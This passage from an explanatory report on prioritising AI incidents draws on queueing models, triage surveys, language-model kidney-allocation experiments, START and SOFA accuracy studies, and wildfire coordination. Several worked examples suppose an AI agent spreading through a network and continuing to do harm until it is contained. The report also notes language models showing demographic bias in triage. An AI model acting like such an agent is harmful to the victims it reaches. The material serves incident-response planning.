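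One rule that Argon and colleagues propose is to choose the patient during whose treatment the fewest others are likely to die. They tested it in thousands of random scenarios in which the urgent patients took longer to treat. When patients were dying about as fast as the team could treat them, always treating the most urgent first reached 18 percent fewer patients on average than the best possible policy, and 57 percent fewer in the worst scenario. The proposed rule reached only 0.05 percent fewer on average. When patients died much more slowly, treating the most urgent first fell short of the best possible policy by about 4 percent, and a rule closely related to the cμ rule came nearest to it.

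*Priority Assignment in Emergency Response* (Jacobson, Argon and Ziya, 2012) also accounts for some patients being more likely than others to survive once treated. It found that simple rules work well if they favour less urgent patients when there are many patients in total, especially when patients cannot wait long. *Scheduling in Service Systems with Impatient Customers and Insights on Mass-casualty Triage* (Jacobson, 2010) tested a rule of this kind with two or three teams. The teams start with urgent patients if the total number of patients is below a threshold and with less urgent ones if it is above. In the main set of scenarios, the rule was never more than 6.3 percent worse than the best policy.

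That result depends partly on the assumption that a patient's chance of dying in the next hour does not depend on how long the patient has already waited. Jacobson also tried fixed treatment times and a chance of death that rose with waiting. In one group of scenarios with two teams and ten patients of each type, the threshold rule's average shortfall rose from almost nothing to about 4 percent. Taking the most urgent patients first fell short by 25 percent. Jacobson warns against declaring any one of the rules best for practical use.

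The general lesson, that a team should consider how many cases are waiting as well as how bad each one is, probably applies to AI incidents, but the percentages do not. Nobody has measured how long AI incidents typically take to contain or how soon help becomes useless. A patient who dies also needs no further treatment, whereas an AI agent that is not contained by its deadline may go on doing harm and still need a team. One fix may also end many AI incidents, whereas treating one patient does not cure the next.

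### Harm that spreads

The cμ rule also goes wrong when harm grows during the wait. Great Circle describes a background data system that is falling behind. This incident is rated less severe than two others, but within hours the backlog will cause failures worse than either.

Suppose an agent is spreading through a network. It does 1 unit of harm in the first hour and twice as much in each hour after that, and it takes two hours to contain. Incident B does a steady 4 units an hour and also takes two hours to contain, and the team can handle only one incident at a time. If the team starts with B, B does 8 units and the agent does 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, for a total of 23. If it starts with the agent, the agent does 3 units and B does 16, for a total of 19. The team should therefore contain the agent first, even though it does only a quarter as much harm as B in the first hour.

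If growth is 50 percent an hour instead of 100, the totals are about 16.1 for starting with B and 18.5 for starting with the agent, so the order reverses. Early growth is hard to measure, and it stops when the agent runs out of systems to infect. A team that assumes growth will continue for too long will overrate every incident that spreads.

Medical models include a milder form of growing harm. In the model of Mills, Argon and Ziya (2013), patients' chances of survival change over time. Herring found in *Prioritizing Patients* that accounting for the decline in those chances increases the expected number of survivors. But in these models, one patient's decline does not make anyone else ill. When an AI agent spreads, containing it also protects victims who have not yet called, so responders should also count the harm it could do to them.

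### Holding a team in reserve

Argon and colleagues prove that, in their model, keeping a team idle never helps if no new incidents can arrive. Real responders expect more calls, so they may wonder whether to keep one team free.

Suppose the only current incident does 1 unit of harm an hour and takes four hours to contain. An attacker has threatened to hit another victim in one hour, which would do 50 units of harm an hour and take two hours to contain. If the team starts on the current incident and cannot leave it, the attack will last five hours and do 250 units of harm. If the team waits for the attack, it can limit that harm to 100 units. Waiting adds 1 unit of harm if the attack never comes and prevents a net 147 units if it does, so waiting reduces expected harm if the chance of an attack is above about 0.7 percent.

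The team has no reason to wait if it can drop its work when the attack begins. Even if it loses all its progress, it is no worse off than if it had spent the hour idle. Jacobson likewise finds that idling does not help when a team may interrupt a job, even if new jobs arrive. A response manager could therefore give the reserve team work that it can safely leave, such as testing whether claimed exploits work, rather than a new intrusion.

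### A simulation of AI risk reports

Most of these models come from outside AI. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisory body that receives about twice as much work as it can handle. The work consists of reports about AI risks, incidents and hazards, so many of the cases are not yet doing harm.

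The reports in the main simulation are artificial. Each month an average of 25 come from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced efforts such as public contests to find flaws, and 5 from experts. Each report has a processing cost and a potential damage, which is modest for most reports and enormous for a few. It also has an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, which measures how easily somebody could encounter or exploit the problem. The priority score is

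ln(1 + accessibility × damage).

Cebrian and colleagues chose the settings to resemble earlier studies. Expert reports tend to take more resources to process and to describe problems that are harder to find but more damaging.

The simulation compared four policies: taking reports in order of arrival, choosing at random, taking the highest scores first, and balancing the scores against coverage of different types of risk. Each policy ran 100 times over 15 simulated months, with the first three months used to set the capacity. The last column below is the average damage divided by the average cost.

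| Policy | Average potential damage per processed report | Average cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority balanced with variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Taking the highest-scoring reports first dealt with about three times as much potential damage per report as taking reports in order of arrival. But those reports took more work to process, so the supervisor could handle fewer of them. For the same amount of work, taking the highest scores first dealt with about 2.4 times as much potential damage. Balancing priority with variety did almost as well by that measure. The difference between random choice and order of arrival is probably mostly chance, since neither policy considers damage and a few enormous reports can shift an average.

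The logarithm in the score matters if a supervisor adds scores together. A report whose accessibility times damage is 10,000 scores 9.21, while two reports at 100 together score 9.23. A supervisor maximising the total would choose the two small reports over one a hundred times as serious as either. Ranking reports one at a time avoids this problem because the logarithm does not change their order. Cebrian and colleagues' formula for the priority policy maximises the total within the budget, but their description and the high average cost suggest that the simulation took reports in order of score, highest first.

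Both policies that used the scores also processed a larger share of expert and crowdsourced reports, largely because the settings gave those reports higher potential damage. The size of the effect is uncertain because the main text scales crowdsourced and expert damage by 200 and 500, while the supplement gives 150 and 250.

Cebrian and colleagues then applied their method to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, of which 152,296 contained toxic content. They used an automatic toxicity detector to estimate the damage and the resources needed to process each case, and the length of the conversation to estimate accessibility. Putting the highest scores first again dealt with the most damaging cases early, while taking cases in order of arrival left some of the most damaging ones waiting. They found a similar but small difference in ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 annotated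 reports, where the average priority of the processed reports was 0.63 with ranking and 0.57 without. These tests show that the method can sort real conversations, but not whether it prevents harm, because nobody followed up what happened to the users.

The simulation's most original part concerns who keeps reporting. Each source has an incentive level I, which changes every month according to

I(next month) = I + γ(π − β)I,

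where π is the share of the source's reports that the supervisor processes, β is the share the source expects, and γ is how strongly it reacts. The level cannot fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.5. For example, if users expect half of their reports to receive attention, only 30 percent do, and γ is 0.5, their incentive falls by 10 percent a month and reaches the minimum in seven months. A separate equation makes each type of risk rarer when the supervisor processes reports about it and lets it return when the supervisor does not.

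When the supervisor focused on expert reports, experts had more incentive to report, while users and crowdsourced testers had less. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience returned. The supervisor would then see fewer user reports and might conclude that users had fewer problems.

Cebrian and colleagues assumed this feedback in their equations and did not measure whether people whom a supervisor ignores stop reporting. The feedback is plausible, however. If rural utilities never get help, they may stop calling, and responders who plan from call records will then prepare for too few incidents there. Responders could check for this with little effort by occasionally contacting a random sample of organisations that have not called.

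### Putting unlike harms into one unit

None of these models can determine how many stolen dollars are as bad as an injury. If the harm in incident A was stolen money and the harm in B was injuries to patients, somebody had to decide that these amounted to 6 and 4 units an hour before the cμ rule could rank the incidents.

The mass-casualty models avoid much of this difficulty by counting only patients. Even so, Jacobson notes that the benefit of treating someone could be either the chance of survival or the expected years of life, adjusted for their quality. The two measures can rank the same patients differently. Cebrian and colleagues use a single damage figure for privacy breaches, biased answers and long-term effects on society, which are much harder to compare.

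Responders can sometimes agree on an order without agreeing on the exchange rate between harms. If harm is steady, B should go before A as long as B's injuries count for more than 2 units an hour, so someone who rates them at 3 and someone who rates them at 10 would both start with B. A team can therefore calculate the value at which the order changes and discuss only whether the true value is likely to be above or below it.

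Some people refuse to equate a life with any number of small thefts. They could apply the cμ rule in two steps, first ranking the incidents that threaten life by expected deaths per hour divided by containment time, then ranking the rest the same way by money lost. But a six-hour job with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life would then come before a ten-minute job that would stop $20 million in thefts. To avoid that, they would have to choose a risk of death small enough to ignore, and that threshold can't be derived from the models either.

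## Experiments on how people and AI models choose whom to help

A mathematical model can rank incidents only after somebody has decided how much each kind of harm matters. Psychologists have studied how people make such decisions, usually by asking volunteers to choose between invented patients, and computer scientists have asked language models similar questions. The language models' answers matter in practice because some security teams already use AI to sort their alerts. But the choices in these experiments come from medicine and classic moral dilemmas, so applying the results to AI incidents involves some guesswork.

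### How strongly people favour saving more

Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016), in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, asked members of the public whether to send a lifeboat to a sinking ship with five passengers or to another with one. Of the 90 who answered, 88 chose the five and two would have tossed a coin, as Taurek would.

The rest of the survey, which 109 people completed online, was about newborns who needed the last bed in an intensive-care unit. When one baby had a 60 percent chance of survival and the other 20 percent, 93 percent of respondents chose the baby with the better chance. About three-quarters did so when the chances were 20 and 10 percent, and only 53 percent when they were 51 and 49 percent. When one baby would live for 41 years and the other for 40, two-thirds preferred to toss a coin. This fits the argument that a lottery is reasonable when it sacrifices little expected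 benefit. Some respondents may also have doubted that doctors could predict a lifespan to within a year. Responders to an AI incident have even more reason to doubt the estimates they make in the first hour.

Surveys can show which rules people would accept and how easily their answers change, but they can't show that a rule is right, because a majority can favour an unjust one. In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents gave the bed to a baby who would be moderately disabled instead of one who would be severely disabled. A hospital that followed this preference would risk the kind of discrimination that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told the legislature to prevent.

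Support for saving the larger number also depends on the setting. Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19*, surveyed 2,298 people in the United States in three studies. In one scenario, an oxygen tank is on its way to a COVID-19 patient who needs it, and someone must decide whether to divert it to five patients at another hospital. People were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in medical cases like this than in non-medical dilemmas with the same structure. Kneer and Hannikainen attribute the difference to the realism of the medical cases, and found no sign that the pandemic had changed people's moral attitudes in general. People's judgements could therefore also differ between hospitals and payment systems.

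### Attitudes to lotteries

People may accept a coin toss to settle a near-tie but still dislike lotteries in general. *Lottery or Triage?* reports a survey of 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021. Respondents read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. A random half were told that the clinic would draw names, and the rest that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. Respondents then rated how appropriate their clinic's method was on a scale from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged 37 and selection by doctors averaged 61. Selection by doctors scored higher in every country, though the lottery's score ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

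The comparison is somewhat unfair to lotteries, because it implies that the doctors can tell who would benefit most, and real experts often can't. *Lottery or Triage?* describes an earlier experiment with Dutch students that tested a closer tie. Two patients would die without treatment, and there was only one hospital bed. Most students said the patients were equally deserving, and 36 percent thought a coin toss would be fair, but only 17 percent chose to use one. Broome's account of fairness favours the coin, since equal claims to something indivisible call for equal chances. Students who picked a patient themselves saved just as many lives, but they could have been acting on a bias they hadn't noticed.

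Some choice experiments can't detect such attitudes because they don't let people choose a coin toss. Street, Street and Flynn (2021), in *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, asked 306 Australians which of two patients was more deserving of the last intensive-care bed. Each person judged 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, occupation, caring duties, earlier health and prognosis. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, an experiment with 1,461 people in October 2020, also forced a choice, and describes this as an advantage because egalitarian values could not influence the answers. Forcing a choice makes it easier to measure which traits people favour, but the results aren't evidence that people want to rank patients by those traits.

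The method of choosing can also affect what people do after they miss out. *Lottery or Triage?* cites a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues of people who had been low in the queue for a vaccine. These people were 22 percent more likely to refuse it later if they had lost out in a lottery than if they did not know how people had been chosen. Refusals were higher still when certain high-risk groups had gone first. Cebrian and colleagues similarly assumed in their simulation that sources report less when they get little attention. A lottery might therefore discourage future callers less than some rankings by need would.

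### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Taurek's islanders could agree on a rule because none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. The philosopher John Rawls used a more demanding version of this idea, the "veil of ignorance", to test principles for a whole society. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) studied its effect on moral judgements in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Before judging the case, some participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want for themselves. They were more likely than other participants to approve of the push. The exercise also made people more likely to choose the more effective of two charities when donating real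 money.

Thinking about probabilities alone does not explain the effect. In one experiment, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians only by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which gave them an equal chance of being anyone involved. Others imagined a nine-in-ten chance. The first group later gave more support to a car that would save the pedestrians.

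Surveys such as Huseynov, Palma and Nayga's *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* (2020) find that the public favours younger patients when ventilators are scarce. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues examined how much this preference depends on the respondent's age. In their scenario, a 65-year-old arrives at a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and there is only one ventilator. Whoever gets it will live to 80. In a first study of 414 people, 66 percent of those who first did a veil-of-ignorance exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53 percent of those who did not do the exercise. In a second study of 1,256 people, the figures were 61 and 53 percent, and the effect of the exercise differed sharply by respondents' age.

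| Age of participant | Accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Only 110 participants were 60 or over. The table also leaves out people who failed a comprehension check. When Huang and colleagues included them, the oldest group's figure after the exercise was 55 percent instead of 62. The change is still large and suggests that self-interest had influenced the older participants' answers.

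This does not mean they should accept the rule. A 65-year-old knows they will not be 25 again, so the islanders' kind of agreement does not apply to them. A better defence of the rule is that everyone has a turn at being young.

Arora and colleagues found no significant effect when they asked people to imagine that one of the babies would be their own, without knowing which. Without this exercise, 93 percent of people chose the baby with a 60 percent chance of survival, compared with 89 percent with it. Since nearly everyone already favoured that baby, the exercise had little room to increase support. It may matter most when people have something to lose, as retainer clients do when a response firm proposes to put threats to life ahead of their contracts. The firm could try the exercise with them while drafting the rule.

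### Names and patients already receiving help

In *Ventilator allocations*, Ritov and Garcia (2022) ran three studies with 1,074 people to test whether naming patients affects who people think should get a ventilator. In the first study, an 83-year-old was on the only available ventilator when a 35-year-old arrived. When the patients had no names, 56 percent of participants would have moved the ventilator to the younger one. When the patients were called Joshua Frey and Jack Evers, 43 percent would have. Across the three studies, naming the patients reduced support for the younger one by about 11 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 18).

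Ritov and Garcia conclude that anonymity helps people choose efficiently, which assumes that the right aim is to save the most years of life. But names are a problem even for someone who rejects that aim, because Frick's and Zameska's reasons for favouring identified people do not apply here. Both patients exist and need the ventilator whether or not anyone knows their names. A response team could guard against this problem by leaving organisations' names off the list it ranks and recording only what each system does and how many people depend on it. That would also make it harder to favour a famous client.

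People are reluctant to take help away from someone who already has it. In Ritov and Garcia's third study, half the participants considered two patients who arrived together. Their support for the younger patient was about one point higher on a seven-point scale than that of participants who were told the older patient was already on the ventilator, though the two versions of the question used slightly different scales.

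*Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, another experiment with hypothetical ventilators, compared this reluctance with people's preferences between patients. Participants openly favoured some patients over others on every characteristic that the experiment varied. Yet the odds that they would let a less favoured patient keep a ventilator were 1.6 times the odds that they would give a free one to a favoured patient. For example, if 60 percent of people would give a free ventilator to the favoured patient, about 71 percent would let the less favoured patient keep one. The odds were 4.8 times as high when the patient already on the ventilator was the favoured one.

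Responders may feel just as reluctant to leave a victim ten minutes after reaching them. They would lose almost no progress by leaving at that point, so they should be more willing to move.

### Language models choosing between patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. People had made the same choices in earlier studies. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits, the models mostly agreed with people and favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed with people more when the younger patient drank more. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of health and drinking, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and might choose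 an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. In 14 of the choices, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent for the models. Consistency is useful within one response firm, because two callers with the same problem should get the same priority, but it could be harmful across the industry. If every firm used the same model to rank callers, the same kinds of victims could come last everywhere. At present, a caller whom one firm ranks low may rank higher at another.

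When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely used it. Other wordings, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose, but the models as a group still rarely declined.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) found nearly the opposite in 12 newer models, seven of them tested both with and without extended reasoning. The models were asked which of two patients should get a kidney. One had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs before stopping, and the other had done none of these. In an earlier study of people, 68 percent gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models did so 9 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 25 percent without it, because most models nearly always opted for a random selection.

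The models held the patient about as responsible for the habit as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But they considered it more unfair to base the decision on that habit, rating the unfairness at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with people's 3.9.

Hosseini and colleagues got similar results whether the random option was worded "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", so the wording does not explain the change from 2025. They think the results changed because their two patients were otherwise identical, whereas the earlier experiments also varied traits such as age. A model may therefore firmly prefer one caller when the two differ in a way that affects its choices, but treat them as tied when they differ only in blame. There were exceptions even in 2026. Llama 4 Scout never chose at random, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to the patient with the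 harmful habit about a fifth of the time.

On this question the models' answers are closer to those of medical ethicists such as Persad and colleagues than the public's are, so a model that disagrees with most people is not necessarily wrong. A manager who reads a model's harsh assessment of a careless operator may wrongly assume that the model has also moved that operator down the list.

Information about warnings affected the models more than it affected people. When the patient with a harmful habit had known the risks, models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient 37 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when the patient with the habit had no easy way to learn of the risks. Patients who had been misinformed got similar leniency, whether the misinformation came from a person or an AI agent. If models treated operators the same way, an operator could gain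 priority by claiming it never received a security warning, and responders could not check that claim in the first hour.

### Equality, benefit and bias

A preference for equal treatment can lead to deaths if it is used for more than breaking ties. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) made 11 models choose between four principles of medical ethics, and all 11 ranked justice above patient benefit, avoiding harm and respect for patients' choices. The models differed more when benefit conflicted with avoiding harm. If two incidents each needed six hours of work and only six hours were available, a model that divided the time equally would contain neither. Responders should test whether a model does this before they let it assign staff.

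*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tested language models on emergency-department triage and found that they did substantially better than older machine-learning methods, especially when given similar past cases. But many prominent models favoured certain demographic groups. They also tended to avoid assigning the most urgent category, which leads to under-triage, or ranking a case as less urgent than it is. For AI incidents, a team could check a model for bias by submitting the same report several times, changing only the organisation's country, size or language.

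Training a model on people's choices makes it agree with them more often. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58 percent of the choices correctly before training and 77 percent after. A simple decision tree, which can be read as a series of yes-or-no questions, got 78 percent. When the training data included coin flips, the models also flipped a coin, but more than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. A response firm that wants to copy its experts' rankings might therefore do as well with a short set of questions, which would be easier to inspect for bias.

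### Whether raters agree about the same incident

A ranking also depends on how somebody has described each incident, and trained raters can disagree about that. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined failures in the systems that run AI models for users. Two raters tried out a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the 156 incidents and revised it where they disagreed. Five engineers then sorted the incidents into four kinds of cause. A second labelling of 31 incidents matched the original about 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89. Its formula is

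κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The correction is important when urgent incidents are rare, because responders then agree on most incidents by chance. Suppose two responders each mark 10 of the same 100 incidents as urgent, and they agree on 90. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Just five incidents are on both lists, so half of the victims whom one responder would help first would have to wait if the other were on duty.

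Raters seem to agree less on judgements that are closer to rating severity. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked how well raters agreed on 150 of them. Before discussing their differences, the raters agreed acceptably on the type of harm. They agreed only moderately on how the system had failed and on which incidents to flag as worst cases, the judgement responders would rely on most.

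A language model's agreement with human raters doesn't show which rater is right. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two people and a model label how organisations had responded to AI incidents. The model's labels overlapped more with each person's (0.76 and 0.81) than the two people's labels did with each other (0.66), where 1 means identical labels. The model may have chosen the labels that most readers would choose. It could help a team apply its categories consistently, but if the categories leave out something important, such as how many people depend on a system, everyone can agree and still rank the incidents badly.

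The raters in these studies worked from records after the event, whereas responders in October 2026 had to judge new reports quickly, and many of those reports were false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real and a responder passes on all of them plus 5 percent of the false ones, the team receives about 60 alerts, of which about 50 are false. A stricter responder would pass on fewer false alarms but might also dismiss some of the 10 real incidents. A team can measure this risk by adding a few realistic test incidents to the queue and counting how many its responders or AI tools dismiss.

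## The record of triage in medicine and wildfire

Ambulance crews and fire agencies have triaged real emergencies for decades. For some of these emergencies, researchers have compared the triage decisions with the outcomes, a harder test than checking whether two raters agree.

### Sorting the injured at a disaster

START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is the usual method in the United States for sorting people injured in a disaster. It originated in Orange County, California, in the 1980s. A paramedic spends about a minute on each person and gives them a tag in one of four colours.

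A paramedic first tells everyone who can walk to move to a separate area and gives them a green tag, for minor injuries. The paramedic then opens the airway of anyone who is not breathing. Those who start to breathe get a red tag, for immediate treatment, and those who still do not breathe get a black tag, for dead or beyond help. Other people get a red tag if they take more than 30 breaths a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or cannot follow a simple instruction. Everyone else gets a yellow tag and can wait for a while.

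On 23 April 2002 a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on in Orange County. In *Does START triage work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) compared the triage tags of 148 victims with their hospital records. They counted patients as truly red if they needed a life-saving measure, such as a blood transfusion or help with breathing, within six hours of reaching hospital. They counted patients as truly yellow if they needed no such measure but stayed in hospital for at least a day.

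| Tag at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |

The paramedics over-triaged 79 patients, or 53 percent, and under-triaged three, or 2 percent. The 2 percent figure understates the error rate because only 28 patients had injuries serious enough to be under-triaged. Three out of 28 is 11 percent, although none of the three needed major treatment. Both critically injured patients got red tags, but two patients are too few to show that START reliably finds such people. Conditions were also unusually good, because the paramedics were ready for a disaster drill due to begin nearby an hour later.

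Over-triage did little visible harm that day because 13 hospitals shared the patients. Those with red tags arrived about an hour before the others. If a single team had treated the 22 red-tagged patients in random order, each of the two critical patients would have waited behind about ten others on average. Over-triage therefore does more harm when help is scarcer, and the response firms that turned victims away in October 2026 had very little spare capacity.

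Some of the errors occurred because paramedics had strapped many passengers to backboards as a precaution and then counted them as unable to walk. At least 22 of the over-triaged patients with minor injuries were on backboards. Responders to AI incidents could make the same mistake with a service that its operator took offline as a precaution, because from outside it looks like one that an attacker has brought down.

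Triage has been more accurate in exercises. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* reports that responders using START sorted 84 percent of 1,090 simulated casualties correctly, over-triaged 13 percent and under-triaged 4 percent. At the train crash, only 45 percent of victims were sorted correctly. Among 100 real patients injured in ordinary accidents, START under-triaged 33 percent, according to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*. Error rates depend heavily on how badly the victims are hurt. Four in five victims at the crash had only minor injuries, so many could be over-triaged and few could be under-triaged. A response firm should therefore not expect the error rate from its last exercise to hold in a real surge.

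START is better at putting patients in the right order than at giving them the right colour. When two of the crash victims had injuries of different severity, the worse-hurt one had an 81 percent chance of having the more urgent tag. More elaborate methods have not clearly beaten it. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a review for a clinical guideline, includes a comparison of ten methods on the records of 195,709 injured patients. For those aged 16 to 64, START predicted death with a score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. None of the other nine did better, and two scored below 0.5. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* found that START and a hospital's own triage scale were equally good at predicting which of 105 earthquake victims in Taiwan could go home. A few quick questions may work as well for AI responders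 as a long form, but nobody has tested which questions to ask.

### Organ-failure scores in the pandemic

START sorts people within minutes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals also needed a way to choose between patients who might use a ventilator for weeks. Many American plans for shortages, known as crisis standards of care, relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A higher total means a greater risk of death, so these plans generally gave patients with high scores lower priority. Ranking by prognosis is one of the eight principles that Persad and colleagues assessed.

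A score can rank patients fairly well overall and still be wrong about a particular group. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 95,549 intensive care patients. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. The score therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death, and triage plans that used it would have given them lower priority than their chances of survival justified.

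Suppose, for example, that 40 percent of White patients with a score of 9 die, but only 32 percent of Black patients with that score do, the same share as White patients with a score of 7. A hospital that ranks by score would give its only ventilator to a White patient with a score of 7 over a Black patient with a score of 9, even though their chances of survival are equal. The doctor applying the rule need not be prejudiced, and could not notice the error from one case.

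*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients before the pandemic, in which SOFA and two other scores overestimated deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients. Some researchers have proposed a modified SOFA score in response. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that among 2,320 patients in Connecticut, Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more, but Hispanic patients were not. In another large hospital system, Black patients with COVID-19 had higher scores but no significant difference in deaths, according to *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*.

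These studies applied the score to the records of past patients, so they show which patients a ranking would have given lower priority, but not how many people died because of one. A response firm that scores callers by expected harm in AI incidents could easily run the same check by comparing its scores with the harm that followed, separately for small and large operators. The scores might be systematically wrong for small operators with poor logs, and no single responder would notice.

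### A lottery in Pittsburgh and improvised rules in New Orleans

Health services have rarely used lotteries. *Lottery or Triage?* cites Oregon, which once drew lots for places in a public insurance programme, as an unusual example. In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which runs 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug that could protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19, enough for less than 1 percent of those eligible. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes how clinicians, community members and outreach specialists designed a lottery whose aims included giving every eligible person a chance and benefiting the community.

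In a weighted lottery of this kind, the organisers can favour some people without excluding anybody. Suppose 50,000 people are eligible for 450 doses and 10,000 of them get double weight. Each of those 10,000 would have about a 1.5 percent chance of getting a dose, and each of the others about 0.75 percent. Timmermann's lottery for rescues, by contrast, gives nobody extra weight.

Pittsburgh had advantages that AI responders would lack. The doses were identical, nobody needed one within the hour, and the hospitals could collect names before drawing lots. AI incidents arrive one at a time and need different amounts of work. A firm could still hold a lottery among the callers of the past half-hour if their incidents looked equally serious.

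When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, doctors at Memorial Medical Center had no agreed rules for triage. Floodwater surrounded the hospital and its generators failed. According to a later reconstruction by the journalist Sheri Fink, the doctors improvised three groups for the evacuation. Patients who could sit up or walk went first, and sicker patients went second. Patients whom the doctors judged very ill went last, along with those who had do-not-resuscitate orders. Such an order tells staff not to restart a patient's heart if it stops. It does not mean that the patient is close to death or has agreed to leave last.

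Searchers later recovered 45 bodies from the hospital. The authorities arrested a doctor and two nurses on suspicion of giving patients lethal injections, but in 2007 a grand jury declined to indict the doctor. Nobody can say how many patients would have lived under a better order of evacuation, because the heat and the loss of power killed people too. But using do-not-resuscitate orders to rank patients for evacuation was clearly a mistake, because patients had accepted those orders for a different purpose. Responders to AI incidents will find similar labels, such as a maintenance contract that lists a system as "non-critical". The person who wrote that may have been thinking about office hours for repairs, not about what happens to patients if the system gives wrong doses.

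### How the United States ranks wildfires

Wildfires resemble a surge of AI incidents more closely than a train crash does, because many separate emergencies need the same crews over several weeks, and each can grow before crews reach it. In the 2026 season, fires had burned 7.3 million acres by 18 August, the most by that date in records that go back to 1994, as Rahim (2026) reports in *Firefighting resources are ‘critically low’ in record fire year*.

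Local agencies fighting a wildfire use their own crews first, then ask a regional centre for help. If the region runs out of crews, the decision passes to the national level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Wildfire Response Framework*. The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (NMAC) decides which regions come first, and each region ranks its own fires. NMAC has four voting members, three from federal agencies and one representing the state foresters. The regions send non-voting advisers. The group's 2026 operating plan requires consensus and a record of every decision. When members decide by text message, an agency that cannot be reached in time is counted as approving.

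The *National Interagency Standards for Resource Mobilization* (2026), published by the National Interagency Fire Center, put protecting human life, including firefighters' lives, first. The other criteria include protecting communities, property and natural resources, keeping enough crews free for new fires, and limiting costs. National control tightens through five preparedness levels as crews become scarcer.

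| Level | National situation | Who assigns crews and management teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regions cope with little or no outside help | The national coordination centre, by criteria set in advance |
| 2 | A few regions are busier and may need help | The same centre, working more closely with the regions |
| 3 | Several regions need crews from elsewhere | NMAC assigns the more highly qualified crews |
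| 4 | Shared crews and aircraft are heavily committed | NMAC assigns all crews and the teams that manage complex fires |
| 5 | Shared crews and aircraft are fully committed | NMAC may direct all firefighting resources and call in soldiers or foreign crews |

New fires take priority over fires that have already escaped the first response. This makes sense because a small fire is quick to put out, and the first response has stopped 97 to 99 percent of American wildfires over the past three decades. The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (NMAC) can also name crews as a national reserve. These crews may keep working on a fire if they can leave for another within two hours. Mathematical models of reserve teams support this arrangement.

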